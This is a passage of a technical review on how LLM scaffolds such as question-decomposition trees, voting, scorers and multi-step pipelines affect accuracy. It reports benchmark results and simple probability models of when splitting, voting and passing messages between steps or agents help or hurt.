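| Chain of thought with one search | 53.2 | 25.7 | 48.1 |
| Self-Ask | 49.4 | 33.4 | 66.6 |
| IRCoT | 60.2 | 34.2 | 63.8 |
| ProbTree | 62.6 | 41.5 | 71.8 |
| ProbTree without retrieved text | 46.3 | 23.2 | 42.3 |

ProbTree beat the better stepwise baseline by 2.4, 7.3 and 5.2 points, or roughly a tenth, three tenths and a seventh of its total lead over direct prompting. Most of that lead came from writing out the reasoning and from searching, especially searching more than once.

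In the last row, without retrieved text, the tree scored about the same as an ordinary chain of thought on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and 2.9 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For this model, splitting the question helped mainly because it produced better searches, as Perez and colleagues had found with trained models.

ProbTree also reached 64.1 on HotpotQA when the researchers added the top Google result for each leaf question. The paper's headline gain of 3.9 points uses this version, but the baselines had no web search, so 62.6 is the fairer figure. The baseline may also be slightly low, since IRCoT's developers reported 61.2 on HotpotQA with a different OpenAI model, whose prompt could fit three times as many examples.

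ProbTree's advantage varied with the type of question. On MuSiQue, it scored 38.1 on three-step questions, compared with 26.3 for the best baseline, but only 23.3 on four-step questions, compared with 20.8. Self-Ask did slightly better than ProbTree on the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that only require following one fact to the next.

None of these comparisons uses the same number of calls for each method. The Harvard tree has four leaves and two other nodes, so it needs 15 calls: one to write the tree, eight for the leaves and six for the other nodes. Some of the gain may come from the extra calls.

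The scores also understate how often the answers were right. In a sample of 50 answers marked wrong per dataset, more than half were marked wrong because the grading missed a correct answer, such as another name for the same person, or because the answer key was unreliable.

### Taking ProbTree apart

Cao and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the scaffold. The table shows the resulting losses in F1 points. The HotpotQA losses are relative to the version with web search, which scored 64.1.

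| Change | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved text | 17.8 | 18.3 | 29.5 |
| Random choice among the three answers | 10.9 | 16.5 | 19.8 |
| Sub-questions in sequence, last answer returned | 12.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| No answers from children | 0.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| No answers from memory | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Majority vote over 9 chains of thought | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Majority vote over 15 chains of thought | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
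| No decomposition score | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Choosing well among the answers mattered more than merging the child answers. But random choice is a weak control because it often replaces a good answer from retrieved text with a guess from memory. Majority voting is a stronger control, and with 15 chains per node it came within two points of the confidence rule on every dataset. The main advantage of using likelihood here was that it needed at most three chains per node.

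On HotpotQA, returning the last sub-answer lowered the score by 12.4 points, while removing the answers from children barely changed it. Unlike the first variant, the second still asked the model the original question at the root, with all the paragraphs retrieved for the sub-questions. Returning to the original question therefore seems to have mattered more on this dataset than seeing the sub-answers. The scaffold did choose the answer from children at 60% of the nodes that had them, so the alternatives must usually have been about as good.

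The decomposition score added at most 0.2 points. With 500 questions, a result near 60% has a standard error of about two points if each answer is graded right or wrong. Testing both versions on the same questions reduces that uncertainty, but a 0.2-point gain is still too small to show that the decomposition score helped.

### Deciding whether to split

ProbTree writes its entire tree before it has searched for anything, so it may split a question that one search would have answered. Jiao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PruneRAG*, let the tree grow only where it has to. At each node, their scaffold retrieves five documents and the model proposes an answer. The program computes

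confidence = exp((1/k) Σ (i = 1 to k) log p(aᵢ | all earlier text))

where a₁ to aₖ are the tokens of the answer. This is the geometric mean of their probabilities. The scaffold accepts the answer if the result is above 0.95. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, the confidence is 0.956 and the branch ends there. If the last probability were 0.80, the confidence would be 0.919, and the scaffold would reject the answer.

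After a rejection, the model decides whether it can split the question in two. If it can't, it names the key entities and the scaffold searches for those instead. The tree has at most three levels. Once the tree is complete, the model combines the results from the bottom up.

Jiao and colleagues also reran ProbTree. These are F1 scores on 500 HotpotQA questions, with the average time per question in brackets:

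| Model | One search | ProbTree | PruneRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 (0.15 s) | 39.3 (3.8 s) | 60.6 (0.47 s) |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 (0.82 s) | 26.4 (3.3 s) | 63.6 (2.3 s) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57.2 (0.60 s) | 44.6 (2.6 s) | 66.0 (1.4 s) |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.6 (1.4 s) | 38.1 (2.5 s) | 66.0 (2.2 s) |

On HotpotQA, PruneRAG scored 3.4 to 8.8 points higher than a single search. It took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long as a single search; the 4.9-fold speed-up claimed in the paper is relative to other scaffolds that search repeatedly. PruneRAG made about 2.1 searches per HotpotQA question, compared with 4.0 for ProbTree, yet both found the necessary documents at nearly the same rate. With Qwen3-8B, PruneRAG also beat a single search on the other two datasets, scoring 44.4 versus 27.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 25.6 versus 16.4 on MuSiQue.

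ProbTree scored below a single search with all four models in this table. Cao and colleagues had warned that it needs a model with well-calibrated probabilities, which at the time meant one with over 100 billion parameters. But Chu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BeamAggR*, got good results from ProbTree with Mistral-7B, a smaller model than any in the table, scoring 50.4 on HotpotQA against 43.6 for one round of retrieval. Their version had web search, unlike the PruneRAG rerun. The rerun's results also changed substantially with the search component. When Jiao and colleagues replaced it, ProbTree's score with Qwen3-8B rose from 26.4 to 40.3. ProbTree's low scores in the table may therefore reflect the prompts and search set-up as much as the method, and they are weak evidence about how far PruneRAG improves on a well-tuned ProbTree.

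PruneRAG's ablations are more informative because they change one scaffold at a time. Scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the key. With Qwen3-8B, removing the confidence threshold lowered the score on HotpotQA from 56.6% to 53.4%, and by 1.6 and 1.4 points on the other two datasets. Splitting every question lowered the HotpotQA score to 42.0%, below the 49.0% from one plain search with no tree, and raised the number of searches from 2.0 to 5.3.

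Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Trees*, found the same risk when they added simple decomposition to a standard search method. GPT-4o-mini's average F1 over the three datasets rose from 45.8 to 51.5, but Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 48.0 to 43.4. Some questions also can't be usefully split. Min and colleagues give the example of asking which country the mountain Selun is in, which takes two facts to answer, but the wording doesn't show where to divide the question.

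### When likelihood misleads

ProbTree and PruneRAG both assume that text is more likely to be correct when the model assigns it a higher probability. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested that assumption with eight ways of generating text and six benchmarks. Across questions in the same benchmark, more probable answers tended to be correct more often, most clearly in mathematics. Among repeated answers to one question, probability was not a reliable guide to which were correct. It was also less informative when the model was less accurate, which is when a scaffold would most need a way to score answers.

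In ProbTree's pilot study, scores differed clearly between right and wrong answers across questions, but helped little in choosing among answers to the same question. On 500 HotpotQA questions, the average score was −0.109 for fully correct answers and −0.176 for completely wrong ones. But when Cao and colleagues drew five answers to each question and kept the one with the most probable explanation, F1 was only 47.8, compared with 47.1 for the plain baseline. Choosing by the probability of the answer's tokens instead gave an F1 of 43.7, below the baseline.

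The choice at a ProbTree node falls between these two cases. The candidates answer the same question, but each comes from a different prompt, so the likelihood may partly reflect whether the prompt contained useful evidence. That could be why the rule worked better in the full scaffold than in the pilot. PruneRAG scores the answer tokens, a method that did badly in the pilot, but it uses the score to decide when to stop, not to rank several answers to one question.

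A model can also assign a high likelihood to an answer based on a misreading. When asked for the father-in-law of Philip III of Navarre, ProbTree's model misidentified Philip's wife from the retrieved text and named the wrong woman's father. That answer scored −0.101, slightly better than the average correct answer in the pilot. ProbTree still got the question right because the answer built from sub-questions scored higher, at −0.033. A fixed threshold at the pilot's average for correct answers would have accepted the mistake.

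Familiar names cause a more systematic error. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models shift probability toward popular wrong options in multiple-choice tests. The pattern remained on MuSiQue when the researchers scored the full text of each option. A scaffold that ranks answers by likelihood will carry this bias up the tree.

The main alternative is to count votes. In BeamAggR, the model answers each leaf from four sources: its memory, passages it writes from memory, Wikipedia and web search. The scaffold turns the votes into probabilities and passes several candidates upwards instead of one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first sub-question has the answers A (0.6) and B (0.4). Given A, the next step yields X with probability 0.6 and Y with 0.4. Given B, it yields Y with certainty. Then

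P(X) = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

P(Y) = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64

A scaffold that kept only A would have answered X, but the combined evidence favours Y.

Chu and colleagues' BeamAggR scored 71.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 36.9 on MuSiQue with GPT-3.5-turbo. Choosing answers by likelihood instead of voting lowered these scores to 65.9 and 30.9. Passing only one candidate up the tree lowered them by just 1.5 and 0.7 points. In ProbTree, by contrast, likelihood had slightly outperformed voting. The results may differ because BeamAggR's vote pools four sources while its likelihood version has to pick one, so the test changes the available evidence as well as the scoring rule.

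Shi and colleagues also use voting to choose the tree. The model writes five trees, and the scaffold picks the most common shape, judged by depth and number of nodes. For each sub-question, the scaffold takes the most frequent of several answers. This works without access to token probabilities, but two trees of the same shape can contain quite different questions. Voting can also fail when most votes share the same mistake, as in the Graph of Thoughts sorting run.

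## Why can splitting, voting and scoring raise accuracy?

A scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, so any gain has to come from how it arranges the calls. This can happen in four ways. The model may solve small sub-problems more reliably than the whole task. The most common answer among several samples may be right more often than a single sample is. A scorer may pick a good answer from a batch of good and bad ones. And the model may answer more accurately when its context contains less text. Each of these can also lower accuracy, and simple arithmetic shows when.

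### Smaller sub-problems

If a task has s steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error ruins the result, then the task succeeds with probability pˢ. With eight steps and p = 0.9, it succeeds only about 43% of the time.

Splitting therefore creates more places to fail, and it raises accuracy only if the pieces are easier than the same work inside one call. If a model gets the whole task right half the time in a single call, an eight-step scaffold needs an accuracy of 0.5^(1/8), or 91.7%, on every step to match it. A separate merging call adds a ninth step and raises the required accuracy to 92.6%.

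Splitting a task can raise accuracy because the pieces are often easier than the whole. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reviews evidence that models solve composed tasks less often than their success rates on the separate parts would predict. Press and colleagues, who named this the compositionality gap, found that it did not shrink in larger models.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer a theory of why several small choices can be easier than one large one. They treat answering as classification, in which the model picks one of m possible answers. Under their assumptions,

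error ≈ c · m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d)

where D is the number of training examples, c is a constant, and d is the intrinsic dimension of the input, roughly the number of independent ways in which the model's internal representations vary. A chain of thought is then a path through a tree, and each step chooses among a few branches. The number of answers the tree can reach is the product of the options at each step. The error is at most proportional to a sum, with one term m^(2/d) for each step.

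The table shows this calculation for 81 possible answers. It uses d = 2 for simplicity, which makes the error of each choice proportional to the number of options.

| Way of choosing among 81 answers | Relative error |
|---|---|
| One choice among 81 | 81 |
| One among 27, then one among 3 | 27 + 3 = 30 |
| Two choices among 9 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Four choices among 3 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 |
| Eight steps, with several paths to each answer | 8 × √3 = 13.9 |

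Error is lowest when every step has the same number of branches. The best number of branches is e^(d/2), about 2.7 here. For N possible answers, the best number of steps is (2/d) ln N, about 4.4 here, and adding more steps raises the error again. Splitting doesn't help when a task has few possible answers. With four answers, for example, two binary choices give 2 + 2 = 4, the same as one direct choice.

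Nadgir and colleagues also varied the prompts so that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote shorter or longer chains of thought on two sets of mathematics problems. Errors were lowest at intermediate lengths, as the theory predicts, though the researchers do not consider this proof of an optimum. They found no clear optimum for another model, DeepSeek-V3, on the hardest competition problems they gave it.

The theory is a better guide to chains a model learned in training than to a new split that a scaffold imposes. It compares upper bounds on the errors and assumes the model can already identify plausible next steps. A question-decomposition tree breaks that assumption when one of its sub-questions is about the wrong person.

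### Voting

If there are two possible answers and each of three independent samples is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.9, this is 97.2%. Taking a three-way vote on each of the eight steps raises the chance of completing the whole task correctly from 43% to 0.972⁸, or about 80%, and uses 24 calls instead of eight.

It matters where the vote takes place. The same 24 calls could instead produce three complete eight-step chains, with a single vote at the end. At least two of the three would be error-free only 40% of the time, slightly less often than one chain alone, because each chain is less than 50% reliable. A final vote can still do better than this if the faulty chains all give different answers.

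With two possible answers, majority voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half. If each vote is right 40% of the time, the majority of three votes is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding more votes lowers accuracy further. With more than two possible answers, voting can still help at 40%, provided that no single wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, use this condition to divide questions into easy ones, where unlimited voting ends on the right answer, and hard ones, where it ends on a wrong one. A test that contains both can improve with a few votes and then get worse. Here half of the questions have two answers and 90% accuracy, and the other half have two answers and 40%:

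| Votes per question | Easy half | Hard half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Chen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, and voting hurt on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because a few large gains, up to 70 points on one question, outweighed many smaller losses.

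These small models get most of the questions wrong, and the arithmetic predicts that voting will do poorly in that case. Strong agreement among samples was not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

### Selection by a scorer

If each of five independent samples has a 40% chance of being correct, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A scorer that always picks a correct answer when there is one therefore raises accuracy from 40% to 92%. A scorer that picks at random leaves accuracy at 40%. One that picks a correct answer from 70% of the batches that contain one raises accuracy to 0.7 × 92%, or about 65%.

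A good scorer can find a right answer even when it is rare among the samples. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that voting converges on the model's most likely answer, whereas selection with a perfect scorer benefits from any chance that a sample is right. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's Minerva model reached 43.4% on a set of mathematics problems by voting over 256 samples, but the right answer was among the five most common for 64.9% of the problems. Extra samples soon stopped improving the vote, while the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples continued to rise.

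A search such as Tree of Thoughts depends even more on its scorer, because one bad score on a partial solution can end the only branch that leads to the answer. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested this by holding the generator fixed and varying the scorer. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries or short Python programs, and three methods used the scores in different ways:

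- **Re-ranking** samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- **Iterative correction** revises the best program for up to ten rounds.
- **Tree search** extends partial programs and continues from the best.

They first simulated scorers of known accuracy by taking the true score and inverting it some of the time. When the scorer was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both other methods. At about 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to overtake them.

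They then used real models as scorers. The table gives the percentage of correct queries on Spider, a database benchmark. A single query with no scorer was correct 62.3% of the time. Scorer accuracy is how often the scorer rated a correct query above a wrong one.

| Scorer | Scorer accuracy | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, reading the query | 67.0% | 58.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
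| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with the result of running the query | 90.0% | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Simulated perfect scorer | 100% | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |

With the weaker scorer, all three methods did worse than writing a single query. Running the queries turned the loss into a gain, but the gain came partly from the database, which supplied information the model did not have. The two elaborate methods beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin only with the perfect scorer.

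Tree search was also slow. On a second database benchmark, with GPT-3.5-Turbo scoring the queries, it took 405 seconds per question, while re-ranking took 24. The 90% threshold comes from tests of one small generator on two kinds of task, so it may differ for current models, which are also better scorers. Search should still depend on the scorer, because the scores determine which candidates it explores.

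### When samples share a mistake

Most of these calculations assume that errors are independent across samples. Separate calls don't influence each other, but their errors can still be correlated because questions differ in difficulty. A model with 40% accuracy could have a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, or it could always get the same 40% of questions right and the rest wrong. In the second case, more sampling, voting or scoring would not help.

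*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, treats this as correlation between voters. If their errors have correlation ρ, three votes are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. The study also models the variation between questions by drawing the chance of a right answer from a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1. Applied to the earlier examples, that model gives:

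| Set-up | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way vote at 90% | 97.2% | 91.2% | 90% |
| Eight such steps in a row | 80% | 48% | 43% |
| Three-way vote at 40% | 35.2% | 39.2% | 40% |
| Perfect scorer, five samples at 40% | 92% | 66% | 40% |

The second row still treats errors at different steps as independent. Correlation between samples reduces both the harm and the benefit of voting. It also removes much of a perfect scorer's advantage, because five samples are less likely to include a right answer. In the study's data, the correlation was 0.96, so three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if the votes were independent.

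Much of this correlation seems to come from wrong answers that a model favours on particular questions. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated independent samples that kept only the model's accuracy and usual distribution of wrong answers on each question. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement seen when the majority was wrong, and for five open-weight models it reproduced almost all of it. More samples cannot correct such a preference, because they make it show more clearly in the vote.

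Combining different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, studied over 350 models and found that models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent votes, and the best single judge outperformed the panel. If the formula for three votes extends to nine in the usual way, as 9 / (1 + 8ρ), two effective votes imply an average correlation ρ of about 0.44.

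### A shorter context for each call

Splitting a task can help even when the steps stay the same, because each call then processes less text. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) calculate the reduction in *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models*. With ten independent sub-tasks, an input of 1,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens each, a model that writes all ten replies in one chain generates the average token with about 1,500 tokens of context. In ten separate calls that each include the full input, the average context falls to about 1,050 tokens. If each call receives only its own tenth of the input, the average falls to about 150.

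They give two conditions under which divide-and-conquer prompting helps. The task has to be too hard, in the sense of computational complexity theory, for a single direct answer, and it has to contain many parallel sub-tasks on which the model tends to make intermediate errors. Multiplying long integers meets both conditions, while adding them fails the first. In tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, divide-and-conquer prompting beat the other methods on multiplication but brought no significant gain over direct prompting on addition. Their proofs also show that chain of thought can in principle solve every problem that divide-and-conquer can, so any advantage of divide-and-conquer over chain of thought has to come from making fewer intermediate errors.

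The method also helped models check whether a summary contradicts its source. Using one call per sentence and then merging the results raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 75.6%, from 61.3% with direct prompting and 64.3% with chain of thought. GPT-4 improved less, reaching 79.0%, compared with 72.7% with direct prompting and 76.1% with chain of thought.

GPT-4's gain may come partly from a lower threshold for flagging errors. Its recall, the share of faulty summaries it flagged, rose from 49% to 70%, while its precision, the share of flagged summaries that were faulty, fell from 93% to 85%. Checking sentence by sentence creates more chances for a false alarm. If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks will wrongly reject 18% of sound summaries. GPT-3.5's precision and recall both rose, which a lower threshold cannot explain.

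With very long inputs, the benefit of splitting depends on how quickly errors grow with length. If a model's loss grows in proportion to length, splitting the input in half leaves the total loss unchanged, but if it grows with the square of length, each half has a quarter of the loss and the total falls by half. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, prove more generally that splitting must give a lower loss beyond some input size when the loss from a single call grows faster than length and the loss per piece stays bounded.

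The share of the ideal score that a scaffold keeps can be modeled as the product of three fractions, which measure how much of the score survives the split, the merge and the model's errors on each piece. With invented values of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, the scaffold keeps 81%. That is better than a single call that keeps 70%, but worse than one that keeps 85%.

Xu and colleagues split inputs of 128,000 tokens into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting helped when models had to find, say, the second-smallest number in a long list, answer questions about a text or summarise it. It made little difference when they had to look up a value by its key. It lowered accuracy when they had to identify a masked character in a script, where the clues are scattered across many scenes. Weaker models working on pieces often beat GPT-4o reading the whole input. The point at which splitting starts to help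 has probably moved as later models have become better with long inputs.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined small steps, short contexts and voting in a scaffold called MAKER. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When asked to write out all the moves in one go, the strongest models of the time had a high success rate only up to five or six disks.

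MAKER uses a separate call for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The program samples replies until one has k more votes than any other. If each sample is right with probability p and all wrong samples agree, which is the worst case, the chance of completing s steps is

P = [1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)]ˢ

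For the 20-disk puzzle this gives:

| Lead required, k | 99% accuracy per sample | 99.9% accuracy per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 2 | effectively 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

Even at 90% accuracy, a lead of eight votes would give about a 98% chance of a perfect run. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks remain practical. Larger pieces take far more computation because votes have to match over a whole sequence of moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a call that handles 100 moves gets them all right only 37% of the time.

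Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The system made all million moves correctly, using at least three million calls. It also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

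The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The strategy is known in advance, and a person wrote it into every prompt. The current position contains everything the next call needs. Each move has one right answer, so correct votes match exactly. The moves are also similarly difficult, and in a trial of 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a model carries out a given procedure, which Meyerson and colleagues distinguish from the ability to find one. Short programs can also solve both this puzzle and the sorting tasks in Graph of Thoughts.

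Pushkin and Abbé applied the same approach to Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 195 moves, and the prompt again contained the strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces it failed on a few of them more than half the time. One such move is enough to make the scaffold fail. If the model always gets 194 moves right, but on the remaining one gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, it completes the task 40% of the time without voting and 35.2% of the time with a three-way vote.

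They then let the model look ahead. When the first votes on a move disagree, their method, also called LEAD, asks for the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and combines the overlapping predictions. These are o4-mini's success rates:

| Pieces per side | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
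| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on the easy moves but more accurate on the hardest ones, where a wrong choice led to contradictions a few moves later that the model could detect and correct. The hard moves also differed between models, so a vote across several models might get some of them right.

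## What does a pipeline lose between its steps?

Meyerson and colleagues could keep each prompt short because the position of the disks contains everything the next move depends on. Most tasks have no such compact summary. In a pipeline, a scaffold whose calls run in a fixed order, the model receives only the current step's prompt at each call. If an earlier step leaves out a fact, the model can only guess it in later steps.

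*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) expresses this limit with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context of one call, and M the message that the call writes for the next. Because M is produced from C alone,

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The message therefore cannot hold more information about the answer than the context it came from. A model may still do better with the message, because the inequality doesn't cover how well the model uses the information. As *PACE* (2026) points out, the argument for a single call assumes that the model's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows.

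### A relation that goes missing

In an invented word problem, a school hires three buses. The first carries 20 pupils, the second carries 12 more than the first, and the third carries twice as many as the second. How many pupils travel? The answer is 20 + 32 + 64 = 116.

Suppose the first step of a pipeline has to list the quantities and the question, and writes:

- first bus: 20 pupils
- second bus: 12 more
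- third bus: twice as many
- asked: total number of pupils

Each line is accurate, but the third no longer specifies which bus is being compared against. If the next step uses the first bus, it computes 20 + 32 + 40, and the pipeline outputs 92. The arithmetic is correct, and a later step couldn't detect the mistake from the list.

### The decomposition tax

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy pipelines lose in this way. They ran each pipeline in two versions. In one, every step after the first sees only the previous step's output. In the other, it also sees the original problem. The model, the steps, their instructions and the limit on output length stay the same. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy:

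tax = accuracy with the problem visible − accuracy without it

The study tested 21 open-weight models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, on 200 problems each from GSM-Hard (a harder version of GSM8K) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The main pipeline has four steps. The first lists the quantities and the question, the second writes the expressions to compute, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

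Omitting the original problem from later steps lowered accuracy most for Google's gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, by 40.5 points. The model solved 15.0% of the problems when later steps omitted the original and 55.5% when they included it. In a single call with a chain of thought, it solved 79.5%. Including the original problem thus recovered 63% of the gap between the pipeline and the single call. The median recovery was also 63% across all the comparisons in which the single call led by more than five points.

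Most models lost some performance between the pipeline's steps. Of the 20 models that ran the main pipeline on each benchmark, 17 had a loss whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. But the repaired pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, so these results give no reason to split such problems.

The version with the problem visible also has longer prompts, and the added length might itself help. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced all but at most one word of the problem with blanks, keeping its layout and word count. This placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, yet accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points on the three models tested. They ran this test only on GSM-Hard, and they did not try using the same number of extra tokens for something useful in the isolated pipeline, such as a second attempt.

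They had predicted that restoring half of the problem's words would recover at least 30% of the tax, but it recovered almost nothing on any of the three models. Restoring three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. In the bus problem, too, most of the text is useless without the words "as the second".

### Changing the message or showing the problem again

The instruction to the step that writes the message can change the tax greatly. Bu and colleagues varied it in a three-step pipeline. The step passed on either just the quantities and the question, or also "every relationship stated between them", and it wrote either a list or prose. These are gemma-3-12B's taxes on MATH-500, in percentage points:

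| What the step passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, relationships and question | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Asking for the list to include relationships lowered the tax on all nine models tested on MATH-500 and on three of four on GSM-Hard. In the bus problem, the third line would then read "third bus: twice as many as the second", and the next step could reach 116.

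The other repair is to show the problem again at a later step, and the choice of step matters. Bu and colleagues tested a pipeline whose first step restates the problem fully, whose second reduces it to a list and whose third solves it. Showing the problem at the third step worked better than showing it at the second on all seven models and both benchmarks, even though the third step depends on the second. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing it at the third step raised accuracy by 23.5 points, nearly as much as the 25.0 points from showing it at every later step.

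Showing it only to the second step lowered gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 2.5 points. This repair lowered accuracy for all seven models on MATH-500, but for only three of the seven on GSM-Hard. It fails to help because the second step still has to write a list that leaves out the relationships, but it's less clear why it lowers accuracy.

### Newer models and failed predictions

The three newest models in the study also paid the tax. These are their results on MATH-500 with the main pipeline:

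| Model | Problem hidden from later steps | Problem visible | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Their average tax was 23.2 points, compared with 33.8 for three older models. The source of the loss also changed, contrary to Bu and colleagues' prediction. In the older models, the loss depended mostly on what the sending step wrote. In gemma-4-12B, it depended mostly on whether the receiving step was allowed to reason again or had to output expressions immediately.

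A more ambitious prediction also failed. Before running two new pipelines, Bu and colleagues predicted that a step would lose accuracy if it could output only expressions, but not if it could reason for itself. In one of the pipelines, the reasoning step lost more than the restricted step on all four models. With gemma-3-12B, it lost 46.0 points and the restricted step lost 9.0. They therefore recommend finding the weak point by showing the problem to one step at a time and measuring the gain.

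The researchers originally registered the project to test a different idea, a classifier that would choose which steps should see the problem. After the experiments, they withdrew the project's seven main predictions, five of which their data contradict. They also decided how to group the statistical tests only after many results were in. This weakens summary counts, such as the 70 of 118 main tests that remained significant after one standard correction. It hardly affects the 40.5-point result, which is far too large to be an artifact of the grouping.

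The size of the tax may differ in other scaffolds. Bu and colleagues' isolated steps receive only the latest message, without the original problem, whereas least-to-most prompting keeps every earlier answer and ProbTree returns to the original question. Both benchmarks are also mathematical. On LastLetter, a non-mathematical task, the tax was smaller in all four available comparisons, falling from 27.0 points to 7.5 in one of them, but these comparisons covered only two models.

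### Hand-offs between agents

Agent systems have similar problems when one model instance passes work to another. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven such systems and sorted their failures into 14 types. Several concern hand-offs: an agent withholds information that another needs, fails to ask for clarification, or loses the conversation history. In one example, a supervising agent instructed another agent to log in with an email address. The second agent learned from documentation that the login required a phone number, but did not tell the supervisor.

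*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analyses the 1,642 annotated records that accompany this taxonomy and finds some kind of misalignment between agents in 53.3% of them. It estimates that about one in sixteen instructions from one agent to another leads to work that misses the request, but this estimate is based largely on one system. Records of this kind show how often a failure occurs but not how much it reduces accuracy.

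In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building AI applications, an orchestrating agent delegates coding to a sub-agent through two free-text fields. In 29 of 292 builds, the orchestrator had a necessary detail but never passed it on. Among compliance tasks, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44. The omissions were not randomly assigned, so some of that difference may reflect harder tasks.

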